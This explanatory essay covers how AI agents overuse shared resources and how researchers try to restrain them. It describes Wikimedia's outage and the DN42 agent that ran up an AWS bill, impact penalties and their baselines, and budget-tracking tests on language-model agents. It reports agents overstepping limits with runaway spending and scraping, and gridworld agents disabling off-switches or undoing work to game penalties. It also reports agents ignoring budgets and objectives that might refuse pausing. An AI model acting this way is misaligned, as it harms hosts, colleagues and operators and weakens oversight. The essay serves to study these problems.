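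Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) gives figures from the engineers' later review. The outage lasted almost four days. At its peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were returning data more than 20 hours old. A client that received this data might have seen nothing wrong, so response time alone doesn't reveal every kind of harm. In an earlier incident, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025), the foundation planned to tell editing bots to slow down whenever the data was more than ten minutes behind.

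The engineers struggled to find out who was responsible. They based their first emergency limits on a sample of one web request in 128, which missed one scraper. They found it only on the Monday, when they went through the service's own logs. An agent can therefore do a lot of damage for days without anyone refusing its requests. The emergency limits also caught legitimate users. According to Novaknown, a hasty block during an attack in January had shut out someone whose program made two requests an hour.

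An agent has reason to label its requests with a name and a contact address, as Wikimedia asks. Engineers can then slow that agent, or write to its owner, without blocking every client that resembles it.

In October, Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation wrote that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent the query service hundreds of thousands of queries (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). Deckelmann thought this "may have contributed" to the May outage. The engineers' records don't name OpenAI, and nobody has shown that its agents were the scraper the sample missed. *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity.

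Even a small load from an agent adds to a great deal of other automated traffic. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) takes that share from the data firm 51Degrees, which also found that visits by AI harvesting bots had risen more than 60% in a year. Wikimedia's bandwidth use has grown by half since January 2024, largely because of bots. *Mining the commons*, an article on Wikipedia and the AI industry, puts scraper bots at 65% of Wikimedia's most resource-intensive traffic. The two shares differ partly because they cover different sites and use different measures, but the gap also fits the point about caches, since a bot's visit tends to use more of the host's resources than a person's.

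Smaller hosts have less spare capacity. *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, November 2026) reported that scraping bots were slowing or crashing academic library sites meant for students, researchers and the public. An archive's public catalogue is a similar site, and the archive's file server may already be handling more than the requests of its 60 readers.

### The DN42 scan

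Network engineer Lan Tian (2026) reports in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that an AI agent asked to join DN42 on May 9, 2026, while Wikimedia's engineers were still looking for their scraper. The agent opened a request on the network's registry, introduced itself as friendly, and explained that its user wanted it to connect and "create an index of the network". It couldn't write code in the registry without permission, so it asked an administrator to handle the registration. It added that the user wanted the job done by the following week, when the key they had given it for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire.

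The administrators pointed it to the registration guide and closed the request. In their chat, members worked out that an index would probably mean a port scan, in which a program sends packets to each machine to see which services respond. One member asked whether published routing data would work instead.

DN42's members generally don't mind being scanned. According to Lan Tian, a scan shows them how their network looks from outside, which can expose a badly configured firewall. People who run scans usually announce them on the mailing list, let others opt out, and keep to "a reasonable request rate". The first two customs were written down in dn42's *Network / Port scans* before the incident, but no number is given for a reasonable rate. The page warns that scans can involve many packets at short intervals and can seem very intrusive. It calls its rules politeness because nobody can enforce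 them technically.

Most DN42 machines are small rented servers. InfoQ reports that the agent decided it needed five large AWS machines for the scan, each with 48 processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, plus load balancers and other services. It planned to scan at 20 gigabits a second, with spare capacity in case something failed. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, and AWS created another copy of the equipment each time.

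Lan Tian describes how some members amused themselves by trying to mislead the agent, waste its outgoing traffic and catch it in a "tarpit" that keeps a program busy with worthless text. The agent may therefore not be solely to blame for what followed. About 24 hours in, the operator shut it down after finding a $6,531.30 charge on their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

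The agent's speed was also far higher than the task needed. A new DN42 member typically gets 32 IPv4 addresses. Scanning 1,000 ports on every address of 1,000 such members would take 32 million probes. At 20 gigabits a second and about 80 bytes a probe, the agent could send them all in roughly one second. But it had a week. Spread over that time, the scan would send 53 probes a second across the whole network, or one every 19 seconds to each member, which is a negligible load even for a very small server.

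The newer addresses, IPv6, are too numerous to scan at any practical speed. One member's standard block contains 2⁸⁰ of them, and trying each one at 20 gigabits a second would take over a billion years. The agent would have needed a list of machines known to exist, which it could have requested from the members when it announced the scan.

The deadline seems to have pushed the agent to work at a large scale, although a week was enough time to collect opt-outs and then scan slowly. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42's members banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people may take part, which also excludes any later agent that would scan at just one probe every 19 seconds.

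## Impact penalties and what they imply about speed

The archive's agent can tell from slower responses that it is holding up the readers, but it still has to decide how much weight to give their delay against finishing the catalogue. AI safety researchers have studied a general form of this question for about a decade as the side-effect problem. If a designer rewards an agent only for completing a task, the agent will do a lot of damage for a small gain. The standard example is again the vase in a robot's path.

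Designers can't list every vase in advance. An impact penalty avoids the list by charging the agent for change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

task reward − β × d(s, b)

Here, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, b is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty should be large enough that the robot walks round the vase, which takes a few extra seconds, but small enough that it still breaks eggs when somebody wants an omelette.

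Amodei and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms to other people. If everyone likes a side effect, the agent doesn't need to avoid it. Most later research measured the proxy, because an agent can estimate change more easily than harm.

### Three measures of change

The obvious measure of impact, whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, is too crude. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a small simulated world in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so both incur the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route, leaving the box stuck in the corner.

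Relative reachability counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(s, x) be γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state s to state x, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If the agent can't get there at all, R is 0. The penalty is the average loss over all states x:

d(s, b) = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it aside, so the agent now takes the longer route. When the discount factor γ is 1, only irreversible losses count. When γ is lower, delays count too, and how much they count depends on the length of a step. If γ is 0.99 per second, a one-minute wait lowers a state's reachability from 1 to 0.55, but if γ is 0.99 per day, the same wait has almost no effect.

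Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which represent other things it might have been useful for. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect in future if it took action a now, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

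penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing by the last sum expresses the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could have achieved by waiting. The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what the designer wants. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, five randomly generated rewards were enough, because wedging a crate into a corner interferes with many goals at once.

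The future-task method begins with the reason an agent's own abilities might matter: somebody may want it to do another job in the same place afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the agent a bonus at each step of

β × (1 − γ) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, Vᵢ(s) is higher the faster the agent could complete that task from state s, and 1 − γ is the chance that the current task ends at this step. When the task does end, the factor 1 − γ becomes 1. This bonus alone would give an agent a reason to snatch food from somebody about to eat it, since a future task might involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare with a baseline b and, where nothing is random, replace Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(b). The agent then gains nothing by keeping a task possible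 that would have become impossible anyway.

### What to compare the present with

A starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. An inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. A stepwise-inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The archive's account held $3,000 when the agent started. Under a starting-state baseline, every dollar the staff spend counts as a deviation, so an agent that controlled the access keys could reduce its penalty by locking them out. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer and the agent only has to walk to a goal. The agent trained with relative reachability and a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating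 the sushi would be irreversible.

The inaction baseline removes that incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the baseline counted it as a deviation for as long as it stayed intact. The agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back. An archive agent rewarded for each new catalogue entry might likewise delete the entry afterwards. The stepwise baseline prevents this because it penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it.

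Turner and colleagues compared the baselines in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
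| Relative reachability, inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In the future-task paper, Krakovna and colleagues challenge the seemingly decisive last row with a case that the five tests don't cover. An agent leaves a house to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door, even though closing it is a useful kind of offsetting. They prefer the inaction baseline, measured from the beginning of the task. To prevent harmful offsetting, they would reward every state in which the task is complete rather than the moment of completion.

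Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find three faults with that reply. A high reward for the finished state could outweigh the harm that state causes, many tasks have no finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. "Keep our archive's catalogue up to date" has no finished state. Lindner and colleagues suggest working out which states are consequences of the goal and forbidding the agent to undo those states but no others, though they leave open how this would work for an ongoing task.

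Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment, so a stepwise penalty wouldn't apply if it spilled coffee in the car. The same could happen with the archive if a colleague's faulty script is going to empty the account by Friday. Any credit the agent wastes on Thursday would have been gone by then anyway, so a penalty based on the predicted balance at the weekend wouldn't count the waste.

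### Requests and credit under a penalty

Suppose the agent needs 900 requests from a shared allowance of 1,000 a minute, which for simplicity resets in full at the start of each minute. The agent can send all 900 in one minute or 100 a minute for nine minutes. It also has $900 of work to pay for from the $3,000 credit, and can spend it all in one day or $100 a day for nine days.

The result under attainable utility depends on the auxiliary rewards. These could be proportional to whatever remains, or they could come from five jobs of different sizes, each worth 1 if enough remains to do it and 0 otherwise. In the request example, the jobs require 50, 200, 400, 600 and 800 requests within the minute. In the credit example, they cost $500, $1,000, $1,500, $2,000 and $2,500. The table shows the total penalty before multiplying by the weight, assuming that nobody else draws on either resource.

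| Penalty | 900 requests in a minute | 100 a minute, nine minutes | $900 in a day | $100 a day, nine days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability with γ = 1, stepwise | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attainable utility, proportional, stepwise | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Attainable utility, five jobs, stepwise | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attainable utility, five jobs, inaction | 0.80 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.80 |

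Relative reachability with γ = 1 does not penalize the burst of requests, because the allowance comes back and nothing becomes permanently unreachable. It does penalize spending the credit, because balances above $2,100 can never be reached again.

The proportional version penalises the burst but doesn't favour a slower rate, because nine small losses add up to the same penalty as one large loss. For the penalty to favour the slower rate, the auxiliary rewards have to reflect that a colleague's job needs a certain number of requests at once. All five jobs still fit into the minute after 100 requests, but only the smallest fits after 900. Queueing has a similar effect, since the last few requests a server can handle delay readers far more than the first few. The length of a step also matters, because if the agent compares states only at the end of each day, the allowance is full again and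 all the entries for requests fall to zero.

For credit, the stepwise penalties hardly depend on speed, and the proportional one is slightly higher for the slow plan because the agent divides each day's loss by a shrinking balance. This matches the colleagues' position after nine days, when they have $2,100 under either plan. But somebody might need $2,500 on the third day, when the slow plan would still leave $2,700 in the account. The inaction baseline reflects this difference because it penalizes a shortage on every day it lasts. The fast plan rules out the largest job for all nine days, while the slow plan rules it out for only the last four.

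The future-task bonus also allows for early needs, by assuming a daily chance that a new job arrives. If that chance is one in thirty, there is a 24% chance that the job arrives during the eight days when the fast plan has left less credit than the slow one. The designer sets this timing assumption through γ, and the agent doesn't learn it from the archive.

These totals leave out the chance that somebody objects. After one day of the slow plan, the director can look at the first entries, decide they are useless and keep $800 that the fast plan would have spent. A penalty would count this possibility only if the agent's model of the future included a director who checks.

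### Whether small steps escape

Under a stepwise penalty, an agent that spends a large sum in steps too small to matter individually can still incur the full penalty for the total. If doing nothing leaves the balance unchanged, each step's penalty is the account's value before the step minus its value afterwards. Before any rescaling, these penalties add up to the value at the start minus the value at the end, regardless of the number of steps.

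Small steps avoid the penalty mainly when their effects arrive later. Suppose the agent puts 45,000 pages, or $900 of work, into a queue that starts at midnight. The balance hasn't changed yet and the agent could still cancel, so a comparison one step ahead shows almost no loss. By morning, doing nothing means letting the queue run, so the spending is part of the baseline. Turner and colleagues found the same problem in their off-switch test. An agent that did nothing at one step could still disable the switch at the next, so the penalty for disabling it was 1 instead of 250 at their usual discount rate. The simpler version of their agent, which compared only one step ahead, failed the test.

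Their remedy was to simulate what would follow if the agent acted now and then did nothing, and to compare that with doing nothing from the start. The agent would then be penalized for the whole queue on submitting it. But, as with the open door, it would have no further reason to cancel the queue if a colleague turned out to need the money. Lindner and colleagues add that this simulation ignores the agent's own plans. An agent that locked a folder of scans for ten minutes would be penalized as though it were never going to unlock it. They recommend simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

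A rule that tests each action separately can also miss small steps that add up. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that gives each of a language-model agent's tool calls a graded reversibility score. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes fixed reversibility classes for such calls, notes that POLAR rejects calls that score below a threshold. Both approaches can help an agent avoid deleting a database, but neither is designed to limit a total. A test that considers only the type of call will give the same answer for the first 2-cent page and the 45,000th.

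### The weight, and side effects that people want

A penalty's weight determines how much credit the agent leaves. Suppose each catalogued page earns the agent a reward of 3 cents and costs 2 cents of credit, and the auxiliary rewards are proportional to the balance. The agent continues as long as

3 cents ≥ λ × 2 cents / balance

If λ is $1,500, the agent stops when $1,000 remains. The ratio of λ to the balance works like the shadow price in ad auctions. It starts at 0.50 and rises to 1.50, at which point a page is no longer worth its price. Lindner and colleagues similarly describe λ as the multiplier on an implied constraint. The resemblance doesn't extend to timing, because the inequality contains no date. At 1,000 pages a minute, the agent would spend the first $2,000 in 100 minutes and then stop for good.

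Choosing λ is hard. If the agent divides by the original $3,000 throughout, it spends nothing when λ is above $4,500 and everything when λ is below that. Lindner and colleagues warn about this kind of jump. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but one reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In Turner and colleagues' tests, finishing the task ended every other opportunity and earned a reward of 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while a language-model agent works, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones.

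No weight can correct a penalty that measures the wrong thing. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent running a chemical plant is penalised for every kilogram of waste, so it may choose a process that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of oxygen. Raising the weight only shuts the plant down. Attainable utility has a related problem because it penalises gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this so that an agent would not benefit from disabling its off-switch, which increases its ability to do almost anything. But an archive agent that found a provider at half the price would also be penalised, because its remaining credit could buy more, even though everyone in the office would welcome the change.

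Impact penalties may also stop a capable agent from working. One extra request can change the order of all later requests on a server, so an agent that predicts every consequence would be penalised for large changes whatever it did. Lindner and colleagues discuss two remedies from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein: describing the world in coarser terms, and comparing probabilities instead of two exact histories. For the archive's file server, the agent could compare mean response times with and without its own traffic.

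### From gridworlds to language-model agents

The early tests were small, and performance fell when researchers made the methods practical. With exact calculations, the future-task agent caused no side effects in the three gridworlds where Krakovna and colleagues could run it, and with a baseline it left the sushi alone. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agent caused 0.12 side effects per run in a room with a vase, 0.22 in the box world and 0.53 in a two-box puzzle. In a three-box puzzle too large for exact calculation, it caused 1.04, versus 3 for an agent without the bonus.

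Wainwright and Eckersley built *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) as a harder test. Its automatically generated levels contain patterns that grow and change by themselves. Agents receive separate scores for the task and for side effects, and the first agents did well on the task but caused large side effects. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife measures the damage by averaging the state of the world over several steps after the agent has finished, which gives slow consequences time to appear. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli got attainable utility to work well in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, but warned in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that developers shouldn't "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

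According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly turned the idea into tests for language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and any other change the agent made counted as collateral damage. This happened in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, in tasks where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. Among successful runs of the other tasks, it was 4.1%.

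That test measures whether an agent's actions were permitted, not how much it did. Its scoring excludes actions that only read data, so an agent could fetch 5,000 scans at ten in the morning, make the readers wait, and still get a perfect score. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, is closer to the archive's problem. Its checks detected an agent that risked crashing the system by using up all the machine's storage to advance its task.

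Another approach assesses the damage afterward. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes software that reviews an agent's whole run for unrequested side effects, which nobody can fully list beforehand, and deducts more points for more serious ones. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures what an agent will give up to avoid killing animals. Of four models also tested on whether they notice harm to animals when booking travel, the one that did best on the travel test did worst on *HarvestBench*. So an agent may notice that its colleagues are waiting and still be unwilling to slow down for them.

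### Counting other people's losses directly

Relative reachability, attainable utility and the future-task bonus all measure what the agent itself could still do. In the archive, this is a reasonable substitute for what the staff could do, as long as everyone draws on the same account in the same way. It fails if the agent reserves the whole request allowance for its own workspace. The agent can still send 1,000 requests a minute, so it has lost nothing and incurs no penalty, while its colleagues can't send any. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2020 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, reports that work on side effects had mostly considered agents acting alone. It also notes that one agent may be able to reverse what another has done. In the archive, for example, the director can top up an account that the agent cannot refill.

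*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds other people's prospects to the agent's reward. The simplest version gives the agent a bonus when it finishes, equal to the expected value of the final state to whoever comes next. This suits a robot that works while a family is out, but the bonus would never take effect in a job without an end, such as keeping a catalogue up to date. Alamdari and colleagues also note that an agent might avoid finishing so that it isn't penalized for the state it leaves behind.

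For agents that share a workplace at the same time, they use

α₁ × own reward + Σ αᵢ × (expected reward of person i)

where each α is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much a person counts. They illustrate the need for it with an agent that takes a tool from a shed and carries it around for the whole shift, long after it has stopped using it.

In the experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. The first agent learned its behaviour, with its own coefficient fixed at 1, while the second followed a fixed plan. Rewards are negative because each step subtracts a point.

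| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With a very low weight on the other agent, the first agent kept the key. Returning it would lose the first agent one point and save the other 90, so it returned the key at any weight above 1/90. At weights above 1, it let the other agent go first, which lost it eight points, saved the other eight and left the total unchanged. So a small weight produced most of the benefit. In another of the paper's examples, too much weight on one agent harmed another. An agent that gave a gardener ten times the normal weight built a fence, and a third agent had to take a longer route.

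The same formula can set a pace for the archive's requests. Suppose that each minute's delay to the catalogue costs the archive 1 cent and each minute of a colleague's time is worth 50 cents. Sending 900 requests at 100 a minute, rather than all at once, delays the catalogue by eight minutes, which costs 8 cents. Sending them all at once leaves 100 requests for that minute, so a colleague whose job needs more than that has to wait a minute. The agent should spread the requests out if the chance of such a job is above 16%. At ten in the morning the chance might be 50%, for an expected loss of 25 cents. At three in the morning it might be 1%, for an expected loss of half a cent, and the agent should send everything immediately.

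All of this depends on estimates that somebody has to supply. Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed how an agent would form a realistic picture of what others want, and they note that different people's rewards may not be on comparable scales. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to people with differing values, which makes rewards even harder to compare.

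Newer work tries to avoid guessing what people want by measuring how many different goals they could achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes such a measure, which accounts for what people know about the agent's behaviour. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the designer still has to choose two discount factors, one for how far ahead people's goals may lie and one for how much their later power counts. According to the paper, an agent with this objective might also manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused.

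To pace its spending of the archive's credit, the agent needs to estimate when its colleagues will need credit as well as how much. If a colleague has a $2,500 job on the third day, spending $900 at once leaves too little for it, while spending $100 a day leaves enough. If the job comes on the twentieth day, both plans leave the account $400 short, and the agent should have spent less in total. Without an estimate of when such jobs are likely, the agent knows only that spending more slowly never leaves its colleagues with less. It can't choose a rate from that alone, because the same is true of spending nothing.

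## How well LLM agents track their spending and the time

To keep to the pace it has settled on, say $100 a day, the archive's agent has to track how much it has spent and how long it has been working. A language model works only with text, so it has to guess both unless some software writes the cost and the time into that text.

Researchers have tested how well models estimate their spending and the time, and whether a running total or a clock helps. In most of these tests they told the agent its limit, so the results show how well agents keep to a stated limit, but very little about whether they would infer an unstated one.

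### Forecasting the cost of a job

Lin and colleagues, who want agents to forecast their remaining budget at every step, tested five models in four settings: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that take several searches to answer, repairs to real software, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space. Each model first worked through a task while the researchers recorded what it used. They then showed the model its own run up to a given step, with the total used so far, and asked for a lower and an upper bound on what it still needed. The model could also answer that success was no longer possible.

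Models that were better at a task were only slightly better at estimating its cost, with a correlation of about 0.35. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 75.8% correct, but only 23.1% of its estimated ranges contained the true remaining cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 71.1% correct, and 36.5% of its ranges contained the true cost.

All five models were too optimistic. In every setting, when their predicted ranges missed the actual value, they were more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still expected to succeed more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their expectations fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. If the archive's agent were as slow to notice that it couldn't finish a job, it might have spent $2,400 of its $3,000 by the time it noticed.

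Even late warnings can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that automatically ending each run the first time the model judged success impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it was the most likely to judge success impossible in a run that was going to succeed. The rule would have saved almost nothing on the search questions, because those runs ended before any warning came.

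The ledger agent that ran up about $50,000 made calls costing roughly $3.30 each on average, so stopping after 100 would have kept the bill to about $330. A rule based on the agent's own forecasts would have worked only if the agent had recognised that its correction would never succeed, whereas software that counts failed attempts doesn't depend on the agent recognising this.

Training improves some forecasts more than others. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban, worked examples alone raised its accuracy in judging whether it would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating how many more tokens it would need was harder. The share of its ranges that contained the true number rose from 10.5% before training to 47% after further training with rewards. A model can raise this share just by giving wider ranges. When Lin and colleagues trained the model on ranges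 1,000 tokens wide, more than 90% contained the true number, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%.

The 47% applies only to that model on that puzzle. Similar training reached 57% on the search questions and 79% on warehouse costs. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another.

For the warehouse's money, multiplying the average cost per turn so far by the number of turns left often did as well as the models. The archive's costs are even more regular. At 2 cents a page, 5,000 more pages cost $100, and a few lines of code can calculate that more reliably than a language model can estimate it.

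### What a running total changes

An agent that forecasts badly might still use its budget sensibly if it could see how much was left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tried this at Google with agents that research questions on the web. After every search or page visit, their Budget Tracker adds a few lines of text stating how many searches and visits the agent has used and how many remain. At the start, it also gives brief advice on how to search when the budget is ample and when it is nearly gone.

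With a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits per question, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of very hard research questions, from 12.6% to 14.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 12.2% to 14.0%. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro did with smaller limits.

| Display | Limit for each tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
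| None | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| None | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| None | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as it had without the tracker and a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. But when the limit was 10 in both cases, the agent spent more with the tracker, because the tracker made it less likely to stop early. Stopping early was a common fault. Without the tracker, an agent that could make 100 searches made only 14 on average before answering or giving up.

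The tracker's text also includes an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. That suits a researcher who has paid for 100 searches and wants the best answer. In the archive, where colleagues can use whatever credit is left, the same instruction could lead the agent to spend too much.

Liu and colleagues gained more by building the remaining budget into the agent's decisions. Their fuller system keeps a plan, checks each proposed answer, and uses that budget to decide whether to pursue a lead or try another. It scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its checks, and 24.6% when it kept making new attempts until the budget ran out.

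A similar display had little effect on programming agents in Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. Ramp gave GPT-5.4 software bugs to fix, with a budget of 50,000 tokens for each. The agent saw a live count of its remaining tokens and a warning that it would fail the task if it ran out. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget, and average spending and success rates barely changed. Lowering the agent's score for every token it used made no visible difference either. When Ramp added a tool for requesting more tokens, the agents never used it in over 5,000 turns.

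Two differences between the experiments might explain their opposite results. Google's tracker came with advice about what to do at each budget level, while Ramp's counter gave only numbers and a warning. Also, a search agent can use less of its budget by skipping a search, whereas a programming agent uses tokens in everything it writes. Neither experiment tested these explanations separately.

Ramp next made the agent decide whether to extend the budget or stop when it reached its limit. The agent extended the budget 97% of the time when the wording made extension the default, and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. The high rates may be reasonable, because the agent had instructions to finish the task and nothing to gain by stopping. But the wording shouldn't have affected the decision, because it had nothing to do with the state of the repair.

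To test the judgement itself, Ramp had a separate model decide whether to extend each of 100 stalled runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. The model scored 1 for extending a run that succeeded, 0 for extending one that failed and ½ for stopping, so it should have extended a run whenever the chance of success was above one half. Six models made the right choice between 49% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All six were right every time when Ramp told them each run's chance of success, so their difficulty was in estimating it from the files and test results. Bad advice from a supposed colleague cut the accuracy of five of them to between 6% and 34%.

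Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that spending controls belong outside the agent. It also overstates its results. Ramp writes that four of the six models approved more spending in almost every case, but its own figures imply that those four did so in only 53% to 59% of runs. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can ignore a counter, but they don't show that handing the decision to another language model solves the problem, since most of those models did little better than chance.

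### Sharing one budget among several jobs

The archive's agent also has to divide its credit among many boxes of documents. *R^3-Bench* measures how well models make this kind of choice by giving them sets of six problems that share one budget. Each set contains three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, in random order. The researchers set the budget at either 20% or 80% of what a model used on such sets when it had no limit. They also ran each problem alone at several budget levels to work out the best split in hindsight.

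Six leading models attempted sets of problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, with and without tools. Across 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and tools, the best split of the budget beat the model's own split in 71 and tied in one. In programming without tools, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 0.60 problems out of six with the 20% budget, but would have solved 1.88 with the best split of that budget.

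No agent could match the best split in practice, because finding it requires knowing beforehand how much each problem would benefit from more spending. An equal split doesn't require this knowledge, and with the 80% budget and no tools, it did better than the model's own split for at least three of the six models. This comparison still slightly favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within that problem's share of the budget.

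Part of the trouble was that models spent heavily on whatever came first. With the 20% budget and no tools, they used between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, when an equal share would have been 16.7%. Every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets. An archive agent with the same habit would catalogue the first few boxes in great detail and have little credit left for the rest.

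Agents with tools could see their remaining budget as they worked, but many didn't change their plans. GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 made no substantial change of strategy in any of the runs the researchers reviewed. The other four models did so in 38% to 63% of theirs. With the tight budget, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had used up the budget on others. With the looser budget, they more often gave up halfway through problems they had solved when given each one alone.

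The researchers then made three of the models try every problem briefly before spending more on any of them. In programming, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.60 to 4.10 correct answers, and the other two models also improved. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the rule sometimes made results worse. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can quickly test a program by running it, so a brief attempt shows where more effort would help. The archive is probably more like mathematics, because weeks may pass before readers' searches show which catalogue entries are useful.

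### Training an agent to keep to a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) asked whether training can teach an agent to work within whatever budget it receives. They used two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, mostly on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests in simulated apps by writing code. The budget was a number of tokens, app calls, or turns. The agent saw the total and the amount left in the text of every turn.

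As in Ramp's test, the display wasn't enough. With 36 turns, the untrained larger model finished 37% of its tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Lamb and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. They compared rules for rewarding a run, including the three shown here.

| Reward rule | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Success over budget | Failure over budget |
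|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing for overspending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
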